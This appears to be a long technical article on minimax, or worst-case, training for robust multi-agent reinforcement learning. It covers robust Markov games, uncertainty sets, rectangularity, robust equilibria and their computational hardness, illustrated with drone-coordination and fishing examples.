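# Minimax and Worst-Case Training for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination

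## Background: how agent teams are trained and what "worst case" means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents may be robots, game characters or traffic lights, and they form a team when they pursue a common goal. Teams mostly learn in simulation, and they often fail when the sensors, teammates or physics they encounter later differ from the simulated ones. One response is minimax training, also known as worst-case training, in which the designer specifies a set of things that could go wrong and the training procedure searches for the behaviour that scores best when the most damaging of them happens.

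### Markov games and partial observation

The standard mathematical model for a problem such as three drones keeping three sites under watch is the Markov game. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and a reward function for each agent. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. For the drones, the state covers positions, velocities and wind, the actions are motor commands, and the transition function is the physics of flight. Each agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.

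In a team, all agents receive the same reward. Researchers often test team learning on a task called cooperative navigation, which is nearly the same as the drone problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes it as a task in which agents have to cover all the landmarks on a map, with a shared reward that depends on how close any agent is to each landmark.

Each drone sees only part of the state. It must act on its own camera and position readings, and perhaps some radio messages. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, therefore defines an agent's policy as a rule that maps the agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The history matters because a drone that saw a teammate heading north should remember this after the teammate leaves its view. Amato warns that policies that react only to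 the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Partial views also make the problem much harder to solve. In the worst case, the computation needed to find an exactly optimal set of policies grows roughly doubly exponentially, so practitioners settle for learning good approximate policies.

### Training together, acting alone

A policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights so that the return rises. All three drones adjust at once, so each drone's environment keeps changing because it includes the other two. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving target problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that the single-agent view holds only while the other agents' policies stay frozen.

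The common remedy is to train the agents centrally and then let each act alone, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach for cooperative teams. In the simulator, a second network called the critic receives information that no drone will have in flight, such as every agent's observations and actions. It estimates $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$, the team's expected return when the agents have joint history $\mathbf{h}$ and take joint action $\mathbf{a}$.

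Amato sets out the basic loop. Each agent picks an action from its own history, and the simulator returns a shared reward $r$ and new observations. The critic's old estimate then meets the new evidence:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}') - Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, and the primes mark the next time step. The algorithm shifts the critic's weights so as to shrink the error $\delta$. It then moves the policy $\pi_i$ of each agent $i$ in the direction

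$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right],$$

which raises the probability of actions that belong to highly rated joint actions. Once training ends, the engineers discard the critic, and each drone flies on its own policy and its own observations.

Lowe and colleagues introduced a well-known version, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). In a cooperative navigation task with two agents, their centrally trained teams had about half as many collisions per episode as agents that learned separately, and ended slightly closer to the landmarks.

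Central training stabilizes learning, but it does not widen the range of partners a policy can cope with. The critic rates joint actions under the team's current policies, so each drone learns to work with two particular teammates as they currently behave. For example, one team may settle on drone A taking the northern site and drone B the southern one, while a team from another training run settles on the reverse, which works equally well. If drone A from one team is then paired with drone B from the other, both may fly to the same site. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a central planner can ignore this problem because every optimal joint action has the same value, but agents that choose separately cannot.

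Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, also warn that policies trained with a central critic can be "brittle and sensitive" to their training partners and may perform well only against those partners' current behaviour. They consider the problem worst in competitive games, where opponents change their play. In a team, however, one agent's bad decision can make the whole task fail, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which also reports that attackers have reduced a team's reward by manipulating what a single member observes.

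### Disturbances and the minimax objective

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, sorts disturbances by modality, meaning where they enter the loop between agent and environment.

A disturbance of observations gives the policy false information, such as a position reading that is two metres off, without changing the drone's actual position. A disturbance of actions makes the drone do something other than what the policy commanded, for instance because a motor sticks. In a team, this can go as far as one drone flying a hostile course and becoming a bad teammate to the others. A disturbance of the dynamics, such as wind or a heavier battery, changes the effect of a correctly executed action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) makes the same distinction between altered perception, which leaves the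 true state unchanged, and altered dynamics, which change it. Rewards can also be wrong, but a false reward signal does harm only during learning, since a drone whose policy no longer changes does not use its reward.

Any promise of robustness has to name what it covers. The uncertainty set $U$ is the collection of disturbances, or of disturbed environments, against which a method promises protection. The perturbation budget is the number that fixes how large those disturbances may be, for example position errors of up to half a metre. Nominal performance, or the clean score, is the reward the team earns in the undisturbed environment it was designed for. If $J(\pi,u)$ stands for the expected return of the joint policy $\pi$ under disturbance $u$, minimax training seeks

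$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u \in U}\ J(\pi,u).$$

The inner minimum gives each policy's worst outcome, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which that outcome is best. This is technically a maximin problem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but researchers still use the older term, "minimax". When agents have separate rewards, each has its own worst case, and the aim becomes a robust equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its worst-case reward by changing only its own behaviour.

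Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, reads the formula as a contest. The decision maker commits to a policy, and an adversary who sees it chooses the probabilities that reduce its expected return the most. If the expected return is then $v$, no disturbance in $U$ can push it below $v$. This lower bound applies to the average, so individual flights can still go worse, and it does not cover disturbances outside $U$. Enlarging $U$ can lower this bound but not raise it, because the adversary keeps every option it had before. Training a neural network by small gradient steps finds neither the exact maximum nor the exact minimum, so a trained team has the guarantee only to the extent that both searches succeeded.

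Iyengar derives the size of the set from data, by including every transition probability that is compatible with past records at a chosen level of confidence. This works for a quantity with a history, such as wind at a known site, but helps less with a kind of failure that nobody has yet recorded.

These ideas are much older than deep learning. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model that machine learning now calls the Markov game. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, he also gave the first proof that its two-player zero-sum form, where one player's gain is the other's loss, has a stationary equilibrium. Littman brought the model into reinforcement learning in 1994 with minimax-Q, a learning rule that solves a small maximin problem at each step instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value,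 as ordinary Q-learning does. He recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he only later learned of the older name, and of convergence results that predate the single-agent Markov decision process. Operations researchers studied the worst case to deal with estimation error. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, let the transition probabilities of a single-agent problem range over a set, and showed that for suitable sets the worst-case calculation takes little more computation than the ordinary one. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (first presented in 2000, with a journal version in 2005), borrowed from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance. They trained a controller against a "disturber" that was also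 learning, and the controller could swing up a pendulum despite changes in weight and friction that made a standard learner fail. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the scheme to neural networks and simulated walking robots.

### Why random noise is not enough

An option that needs less compute is to add random disturbances during training and maximise the average return. This noise teaches a policy to tolerate small errors, but it seldom produces the disturbances that the policy handles worst. For example, random gusts push three drones in all directions, and over a flight the pushes largely cancel. An adversary with the same maximum force can wait until two drones pass close together and then push them into each other.

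*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests increasingly sophisticated disturbances to the observations of one agent or all agents. The mildest is Gaussian noise. A greedy attack uses gradients to find a small change at each time step that misleads the policy. A learned attack comes from an adversary with its own policy, which can give up immediate damage to put the team in a worse position later.

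Testing against a random opponent can fail to reveal large differences between policies, as Littman's 1994 experiment shows. He trained four policies for a simple soccer game on a grid, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. Against an opponent that moved at random, all four won between 99.3% and 99.5% of their games. He then froze each policy and trained a fresh adversary, an opponent the policy had never met in training, solely to beat it. Against these adversaries, the Q-learning policies won no games, while the minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%. An exact minimax policy would have broken even, and Littman attributed the shortfall to incomplete training. Part of the gap between the two methods is specific to this game, in which every predictable attack has a perfect defence and ordinary Q-learning produces only predictable policies.

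Pinto and colleagues trained the main policy, the protagonist, alongside an adversary, alternating between the two. The protagonist learns the task while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then the adversary learns where to push while the protagonist stays fixed. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The researchers rejected an adversary that never changes because the protagonist could learn its behavior. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the adversary learned a non-obvious strategy of pushing in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole. The protagonist could have absorbed the opposite push by slowing down.

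The budget here is the force available to the adversary. At zero force the method reduces to ordinary training, and with too much force learning becomes unstable or the task impossible. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On four simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average than conventionally trained ones, and they generally held up better when the researchers changed the body's mass or the friction of the ground. They also earned more with no disturbance, so robust training need not reduce performance without disturbances. One plausible reason is that ordinary training often stops well short of the best policy, which leaves room for improvement through practice against an adversary. These experiments used single bodies with no teammates, so they did not test coordination.

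### Two plans for three drones

The trade-off is easier to see when both candidate policies are already as good as they can be. Suppose the drones' designers must choose between two finished plans. Under the tight plan, the drones stay in constant radio contact and swap sites whenever another drone is better placed. Under the loose plan, each drone keeps to its own site and ignores the radio, which makes coverage somewhat slower. The scores for both plans are invented.

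| Condition | Tight plan | Loose plan |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 10 | 8 |
| Radio link fails | 2 | 7 |
| One drone lost (nobody modelled this) | 6 | 3 |

Suppose the uncertainty set contains only the first two conditions. The tight plan's worst score is 2 and the loose plan's is 7, so minimax picks the loose plan, which scores 2 points lower when nothing goes wrong and 5 points higher when the link fails. If the link fails with probability $p$, the tight plan averages $10(1-p)+2p = 10-8p$ and the loose plan $8(1-p)+7p = 8-p$, so the loose plan has the higher average only if $p$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. At a failure rate of 5%, the averages are 9.6 and 7.95, so minimax gives up 1.65 points on average to protect against a link failure. That may be worthwhile if a score of 2 means wrecked drones, and wasteful if it means late photographs.

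Now suppose one drone crashes. Under the tight plan, the two remaining drones notice the gap over the radio and spread out, for a score of 6. Under the loose plan, neither drone takes over the empty site, and the score is 3. The "robust" plan is therefore the worse choice here, despite its guaranteed minimum of 7. The minimax calculation was correct, but the set of failures it covered did not include losing a drone. The two failures also differ in modality, since a dead radio removes part of what the drones observe, while a lost drone changes what one agent does. The loose plan tolerates a dead radio because its drones act independently, which is also why they don't cover for a lost teammate.

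Adding the lost drone to the uncertainty set does not fix this, because minimax still picks the loose plan. That plan's worst score over all three conditions is now 3, compared with 2 for the tight plan. A better answer would be a plan not in the table, perhaps one with fixed sites and a rule for taking over any site that is visibly empty. Minimax over a wider uncertainty set favors such a plan, but only if the training procedure can find it.

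## Robust Markov games: the definition and what an equilibrium promises

One small table was enough to choose between the tight plan and the loose plan because there were only three conditions to consider. A real mission runs for hundreds of steps, and at each step the wind or the battery may behave a little differently than in the simulator. The robust Markov game extends the worst-case calculation to such missions, and to agents that have different rewards or prepare for different disturbances.

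### The formal model

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) defines the game with $n$ agents, a fixed number of time steps $H$, and finitely many states and actions. At step $h$ the agents observe the state $s$ and choose a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and agent $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})$ between 0 and 1.

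Up to this point it is an ordinary Markov game. An ordinary game has a single transition function, whereas the robust game has a nominal one, $P^0$, which usually comes from the simulator, and a ball of alternatives around it for each agent:

$$\mathcal{U}_i = \left\{P :\ d\big(P_h(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{a}),\,P^0_h(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{a})\big) \le \sigma_i \ \text{ for every } h, s \text{ and } \mathbf{a}\right\}.$$

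The ball is agent $i$'s uncertainty set, and its radius $\sigma_i$ is the perturbation budget. Shi and colleagues use total variation for the distance $d$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. A radius of 0.2 therefore lets the adversary move up to 20 percentage points of probability from some outcomes to others.

Let $V^{\pi,P}_{i,h}(s)$ be the reward that agent $i$ can expect from step $h$ onwards if the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$ and the dynamics are $P$. Its robust value is the lowest such figure in its set:

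$$V^{\pi,\sigma_i}_{i,h}(s) = \min_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}_i} V^{\pi,P}_{i,h}(s).$$

Each agent takes its own minimum, so $n$ agents have $n$ adversaries, and Shi and colleagues describe the result as a game with $2n$ players. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) calls the adversary "nature" and also lets it choose the rewards from a set. In both papers every agent sees the full state, unlike the three drones. False observations need a separate theory, covered later.

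### Why the adversary chooses separately at every step

The words "for every $h$, $s$ and $\mathbf{a}$" in the definition limit the disturbance separately at each combination of step, state and joint action. The adversary can therefore use the largest allowed disturbance at every combination, and what it does in one state never restricts what it can do in the next. This property is called rectangularity, because letting each coordinate range over its own interval regardless of the others produces a rectangle. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the single-agent case, suggests a visual check. In a diagram of the states, no unknown parameter should govern the transitions out of two different states, and no constraint should link the parameters of different states.

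Rectangularity allows the calculation to run backwards from the end of the mission. At the last step there is no future, so the value of each state is just the expected reward there. One step earlier, the values of all possible next states are known, and the adversary only has to find, for each state and joint action, the allowed probabilities that make the expected next value smallest. The same operation then gives the values for the step before that, and so on back to the start:

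$$V^{\pi,\sigma_i}_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\pi_h(s)}\Big[\, r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_i(h,s,\mathbf{a})} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V^{\pi,\sigma_i}_{i,h+1}(s')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_i(h,s,\mathbf{a})$ is the part of the ball for step $h$, state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The local minima give the overall minimum because the separately chosen probabilities together form a transition function in $\mathcal{U}_i$.

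Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9, leading to a state worth 10 in later reward, and otherwise leads to a state worth 0. Its nominal value is 9. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from success to failure, which leaves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and lowers the value to 7. This is the largest shift allowed, because its total-variation distance is $(0.2+0.2)/2 = 0.2$. When there are more than two outcomes, the adversary takes probability from the best ones first and gives all of it to the worst.

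A computer can get the same answer by searching over one number. Shi and colleagues use an equivalent formula in which every next-step value above a cap $\alpha$ is cut down to $\alpha$:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P^0}\big[\min(V,\alpha)\big] - \sigma\,\big(\alpha - \min V\big)\Big\}.$$

In the example this is $0.9\alpha - 0.2\alpha = 0.7\alpha$, which is largest at $\alpha = 10$, where it again equals 7. One robust step therefore takes little more computation than an ordinary one.

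The losses compound because the full budget is available again at every step. If a drone has to pass two such gates in a row to reach the state worth 10, the nominal value is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 8.1$ and the robust value is $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 10 = 4.9$.

A designer generally cannot drop rectangularity and keep the backward calculation. For a single agent, Grand-Clément proves that this step-by-step method gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor exactly when the uncertainty set, with all mixtures of its members added, is rectangular. On any other set, the method in effect computes the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains it, which gives a valid lower bound that may be too low. Without any structure, even approximating the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, as *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust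 MDPs* (2026) notes, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

A robust Nash equilibrium is the robust equilibrium already described, with the added condition that the agents choose their actions independently. Formally, for every agent $i$, every starting state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V^{\pi,\sigma_i}_{i,1}(s)\ \ge\ V^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}),\,\sigma_i}_{i,1}(s),$$

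where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. The adversary may answer the deviation with different dynamics, so the two sides of the inequality can refer to different worst cases.

The other two concepts let agents coordinate through a shared random signal. For example, when two drones approach a narrow gap from opposite sides, the signal can recommend that one go and the other wait. The waiting drone gains nothing by going, since it would hit the other. A joint policy is a robust correlated equilibrium if no agent can raise its worst-case reward with a rule that replaces some recommended actions with others. It is a robust coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent can raise its worst-case reward by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust correlated equilibrium, and every robust correlated equilibrium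 is also a robust coarse correlated equilibrium.

Shi and colleagues reduce all three equilibrium concepts to one-shot games. At each state and step, the backward calculation builds a table of each agent's robust value for every joint action. An ordinary equilibrium of that table is the robust equilibrium for that state and step, and the calculation then uses its values for the preceding step. The choice of concept matters in practice because Nash equilibria are generally much harder to compute than the other two.

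### When an equilibrium exists

Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, proved that an equilibrium defined by $n$ separate worst cases exists under fairly mild conditions. The game goes on forever with discounted costs, and the players use stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. The numbers of players, states and actions are finite, and the unknown costs and transition probabilities lie in compact (closed and bounded) sets. All players know these sets, and each knows that the others also plan for the worst.

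Their proof has two parts. The first holds the strategies of all players but one fixed, which leaves the remaining player with a single-agent robust problem. Each repetition of the worst-case calculation shrinks the difference between any two guesses at that player's values by a constant factor, so the guesses converge to a single answer. The second part considers the map from each combination of strategies to the players' best replies. A player's worst-case reward is a minimum of functions that are linear in its own strategy, so any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Kardeş and colleagues also show that the worst case varies continuously with the strategies. Kakutani's theorem, a standard result about such maps, then guarantees an equilibrium, which is a combination in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. They left open whether players lose anything by restricting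 themselves to stationary strategies.

Zhang and colleagues applied this theorem directly to prove that an equilibrium exists in their own model, which gives each agent a separate set of possible rewards. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) credits Blanchet and colleagues with a proof by backward induction for missions of fixed length.

A stationary robust equilibrium may not exist when agents care about their average reward over an unlimited time, as a warehouse fleet might. Roch and Wang construct a two-player game with three states and two actions that has none. In that game, a change in a player's policy can let the adversary abruptly alter which states trap the players permanently. The worst-case reward can therefore jump, but the existence proof requires it to vary smoothly. They show that an equilibrium does exist under extra conditions,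 the simpler of which is that every state remains reachable from every other, whatever the agents do and whichever dynamics in the set apply.

A team with one shared reward and one shared uncertainty set hardly needs these theorems, because a central planner can compute the joint policy with the best worst case. Garrido-Merchán points out that robust policies need no randomness when the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, so each agent can carry out its part of the plan without a shared signal. The planner has already considered every change an agent could make alone, so no such change can improve the worst case, and the minimax plan is a robust Nash equilibrium.

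### The fishing example

Shi and colleagues use a small invented game to show why ordinary equilibria can be fragile. A fisherman and a police officer play many rounds. The state is the number of times the fisherman has been punished, from 0 to 100, and at 100 he loses his licence. Each round, he fishes legally or illegally, and the officer chooses whether to patrol. Illegal fishing leads to a punishment with probability $p$, whether or not the officer patrols.

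The fisherman loses 1 per round if he fishes legally. If he fishes illegally, he loses 20 when he is punished and nothing otherwise, or $20p$ on average. The officer earns 1 by staying in, whatever the fisherman does. If she patrols, she earns nothing when the fishing is legal. When it is illegal, she earns 3 if the fisherman escapes punishment and 1 if he is punished, or $3-2p$ on average. Shi and colleagues set the rewards in the state with 100 punishments so that its expected payoffs match those in every other state, and each round can then be analysed on its own.

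The fisherman's decision changes at $20p = 1$, or $p = 0.05$. City A has $p = 0.049$ and city B has $p = 0.051$. In city A illegal fishing costs 0.98 on average, slightly less than legal fishing, so he breaks the law and the officer patrols, since 2.902 is more than 1. In city B it costs 1.02, so he obeys the law and she stays in. Given enough rounds, the fisherman in city A is certain to lose his licence, while the one in city B is never punished, although $p$ differs by only 0.002.

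In the robust version, each player allows for an error of 0.005 in $p$.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal $p$ | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Average cost of illegal fishing | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Ordinary equilibrium | illegal, patrol | legal, no patrol |
| Worst-case cost of illegal fishing | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Robust equilibrium | legal, no patrol | legal, no patrol |

The fisherman now compares a certain cost of 1 with a worst-case cost of 1.08 in one city and 1.12 in the other, so he fishes legally in both. A policy computed for one city therefore works unchanged in the other.

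Planning for the worst case moves the fisherman's switching point but doesn't remove it. The robust fisherman changes his mind when $20(p+0.005) = 1$, at a nominal $p$ of 0.045, so two cities with nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046 would again produce opposite results. The example shows only that robust planning put a margin between the original cities and the switching point.

If $p$ in city A really is 0.049, the margin lowers both players' payoffs. The fisherman earns 0.02 less per round under the robust equilibrium than under the ordinary one, and the officer earns 1 instead of 2.902. Shi and colleagues note that the example illustrates uncertainty in general and does not belong to the class of games they analyse. One unknown $p$ governs the transitions out of 100 different states, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular, and $p$ affects the rewards as well as the dynamics.

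### What the guarantee says

Suppose the agents follow a robust equilibrium $\pi^*$. Then for agent $i$,

$$V^{\pi^*,P}_{i,1}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi^*,\sigma_i}_{i,1}(s)\quad\text{for every } P \text{ in } \mathcal{U}_i.$$

Agent $i$'s expected reward cannot fall below its robust value as long as the true dynamics lie in agent $i$'s set and the other agents keep to their equilibrium policies. If the sets differ between agents, this guarantee holds for every agent only if the true dynamics lie in all of the sets.

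The inequality follows from the definition of the minimum, so it holds for any joint policy, including a bad one. An equilibrium also guarantees that no agent could have raised its worst-case value by changing only its own policy.

The condition about the other agents is easy to overlook. Kardeş and colleagues state that their players are robust to errors in the data of the game, not to each other's strategies. A ball of dynamics does give some protection against unreliable teammates. If a fault replaces one drone's command with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the transition probabilities that the rest of the team faces change by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. A radius of 0.2 thus covers a teammate that misbehaves on about one step in five. A crashed drone misbehaves on every step, and covering that in general takes a radius of 1. At that radius the ball contains all conceivable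 dynamics, and the adversary can send the team to the worst state in the model at every step, so the calculation gives almost no guidance about which plan to prefer. It is better to model a crashed teammate directly, as a disturbance of actions.

### Agents that plan for different worlds

Agents with opposed interests prepare for incompatible worst cases. Suppose one player pays another 10 if the action in the earlier example succeeds, which has a nominal probability of 0.9. With a radius of 0.2, the receiver plans for a success rate of 0.7 and values the game at 7. The payer plans for a success rate of 1 and values it at −10. The two values add up to −3 even though the payments always sum to zero, and at most one of the two success rates can be correct. Kardeş and colleagues observed that zero-sum games stop being zero-sum in this way. Roch and Wang explain that the classical minimax theory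 behind Shapley's result therefore no longer applies, even to two players with exactly opposite rewards.

Teammates share a reward, but they can still disagree if their radii differ. Suppose the team can either try the two gates, which have a nominal value of 8.1 and a robust value of 4.9, or turn back at once for a certain reward of 6. A drone with a radius of 0 prefers the gates, while a drone with a radius of 0.2 prefers to turn back. A designer who wants a team to agree on a plan should therefore give all its members the same uncertainty set, even though the definition does not require it.

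A robust equilibrium also doesn't have to be the team's best plan. Suppose two drones must use the same radio channel, and the worst-case reward is 9 if both use channel A, 6 if both use channel B, and 0 if they use different ones. Both drones using channel B is a robust Nash equilibrium, since a drone that switches alone lowers the reward from 6 to 0. The team's minimax plan is for both to use channel A, but neither drone can bring about that switch alone. Garrido-Merchán notes that when a one-shot game has several equilibria with different payoffs, the agents need an outside rule for choosing among them, and all must use the same rule. In the backward calculation, this problem can arise at every state and every step. Proving that a training algorithm converges to a robust equilibrium therefore gives little information about how well the team will perform.

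### Disturbances that could never happen together

Rectangularity makes the calculation possible, but it also lets the adversary combine disturbances that never occur together. Consider a drone that flies to a site and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.9 in a tailwind and 0.5 in a headwind, and completing both is worth 10. A steady wind is a headwind on exactly one leg, so the flight is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$. A rectangular adversary chooses the wind separately for each leg and makes it a headwind both times, so the value drops to $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 2.5$. The minimax policy would then choose a certain reward of 3 over the flight.

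The adversary's choice can also depend on the joint action, as if the wind changed direction in response to the drones' latest commands. A total-variation ball does not account for the distance between states, so the adversary may shift probability to any state in the model, including those the nominal dynamics could never reach in one step, such as the far side of the map.

Agents can also learn from a steady disturbance. After the outward leg, the drone knows which way the wind blows. This knowledge is of no use in a rectangular model, because the adversary chooses afresh at every step. Kardeş and colleagues explicitly assume that the uncertain quantities take new values each time the game visits a state, so players cannot learn anything beyond the set itself. With general sets, according to Grand-Clément, the best policy may have to depend on the whole history. A rectangular model therefore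 describes gusts reasonably well but is poorly suited to lasting conditions such as a heavy battery or a bent propeller.

Researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that are less pessimistic but still tractable. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but a single choice must cover all the actions available there. This rules out the wind that reacts to commands but not the one that turns between the two legs. It can also make randomised policies necessary, since an unpredictable agent has an advantage over an adversary that commits first. r-rectangularity builds the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors, which the adversary disturbs. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* reports that neither condition implies the other, and that a policy's worst case can be calculated efficiently under both.

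### How much a small miss can cost

The guarantee covers only the dynamics in the set, but a policy's performance does not collapse when the true dynamics lie slightly outside it, and we can calculate the possible loss. Suppose the true dynamics $P$ are within $\sigma_i + \delta$ of the nominal dynamics $P^0$ at every step, state and joint action, where $\sigma_i$ is the radius of the set. Moving $P$ towards $P^0$ gives dynamics $P'$ that lie inside the set and differ from $P$ by at most $\delta$.

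At step $h$, replacing $P'$ by $P$ shifts at most $\delta$ of probability from better states to worse ones. After that step, $H-h$ steps remain, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so a better state can be worth at most $H-h$ more than a worse one. The loss that enters at step $h$ is at most $\delta(H-h)$. Adding up the steps gives

$$V^{\pi,P'}_{i,1}(s) - V^{\pi,P}_{i,1}(s)\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\delta\,(H-h)\ =\ \frac{\delta H(H-1)}{2}.$$

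The reward under $P'$ is at least the guaranteed floor, so the reward under $P$ is at least the floor minus this bound. For a mission of 100 steps and an overshoot of 0.01, the bound is $0.01 \times 100 \times 99/2 = 49.5$, out of a maximum reward of 100. Doubling the mission length roughly quadruples the bound.

The bound is somewhat pessimistic because it allows a mission that has already failed to fail again. Consider a 100-step mission that earns 1 per step until it fails and nothing afterwards. If it never fails under the dynamics in the set, but the true dynamics add a failure probability of 0.01 per step, its expected reward drops from 100 to 63.4. This loss of 36.6 is the largest that an overshoot of this size can cause. It is still more than a third of the reward, and a designer would have trouble detecting the one-percentage-point error behind it in simulator data.

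A larger radius reduces the effect. Shi and colleagues prove that under a total-variation ball, an agent's robust values in any two states differ by at most $1/\sigma_i$, however long the mission. The adversary can already send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma_i$ at every step, which limits the advantage of being in a good state. Replacing $H-h$ with the smaller of $H-h$ and $1/\sigma_i$ in the sum tightens the bound on how far the reward can fall below the floor. With a radius of 0.05, the bound drops from 49.5 to 17.9.

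However, the floor is much lower at a larger radius. In the same mission, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary cause a failure with probability 0.05 per step, and the guaranteed reward is 19.9 out of 100. An overshoot of 0.01 lowers the reward to 16.6. This drop below the floor is small because the guarantee already excluded most of the reward.

All these figures measure changes in the dynamics. A false position reading leaves $\delta$ at zero but can still send a drone into a wall. The derivation assumes that each policy acts on the true state, so it doesn't cover a policy that acts on a false one.

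## How hard robust equilibria are to compute and learn

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a robust equilibrium exists but gives no procedure for finding one. Finding one takes computing time even when the designer knows the game exactly, and usually the designer must also learn the nominal dynamics from samples. The computing time and the number of samples needed can both grow exponentially with the number of agents.

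### Computing an equilibrium of a known game

Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player games with arbitrary rewards. Two-player zero-sum games are the classic exception, because linear programming solves them quickly.

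Uncertain rewards remove this exception. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for a zero-sum game with two players, one state and one step, in which each reward has its own range of error. Their proof encodes an arbitrary two-player game as a robust zero-sum one. Because each player plans for its own worst case, their payoffs no longer have to add up to zero, and the right nominal reward and two errors can produce any pair of payoffs whose sum is zero or less. Subtracting a large enough constant from all the payoffs of any two-player game puts it in this form without changing its equilibria. A fast solver for robust zero-sum games could therefore solve every two-player game quickly. The problem is also PPAD-hard when the dynamics are uncertain instead of the rewards, even with only two states and two steps.

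This problem doesn't arise for a team with one shared reward and one shared uncertainty set, because a planner only has to pick the best joint action at each state and step. It doesn't arise for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria either, because linear programming finds them in polynomial time, as Shi and colleagues point out. But that time is polynomial in the size of a table with an entry for every joint action, which can be enormous.

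### Robustness as a penalty on the policy

McMahan and colleagues also show that a robust game is equivalent to an ordinary game with a penalty. In a one-shot game with uncertain rewards, player $i$'s robust value is

$$V_i(\pi) = \pi_i^{\top} r_i\, \pi_{-i} - \Omega_i(\pi),$$

where $r_i$ is the table of nominal rewards and $\Omega_i(\pi)$ is the largest loss that any error in the uncertainty set can inflict on the joint policy $\pi$. A joint policy is a robust Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game with this penalty included. Machine-learning researchers call such a penalty a regulariser.

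Suppose that, for each action of the opponent, the vector of errors in a player's rewards has Euclidean length at most $\alpha$. The penalty is then $\alpha\lVert\pi_i\rVert_2$, which is $\alpha$ times the square root of the sum of the player's squared action probabilities. This penalty is $\alpha$ for a player that always takes the same action and about $0.71\alpha$ for one that mixes evenly between two actions. If the two actions earn 10 and 9 and $\alpha$ is 2, always taking the first earns $10-2=8$ in the worst case, and the even mixture earns $9.5-1.41=8.09$. The robust player gives up half a point of nominal reward because mixing stops the adversary from concentrating the whole error on the only action played.

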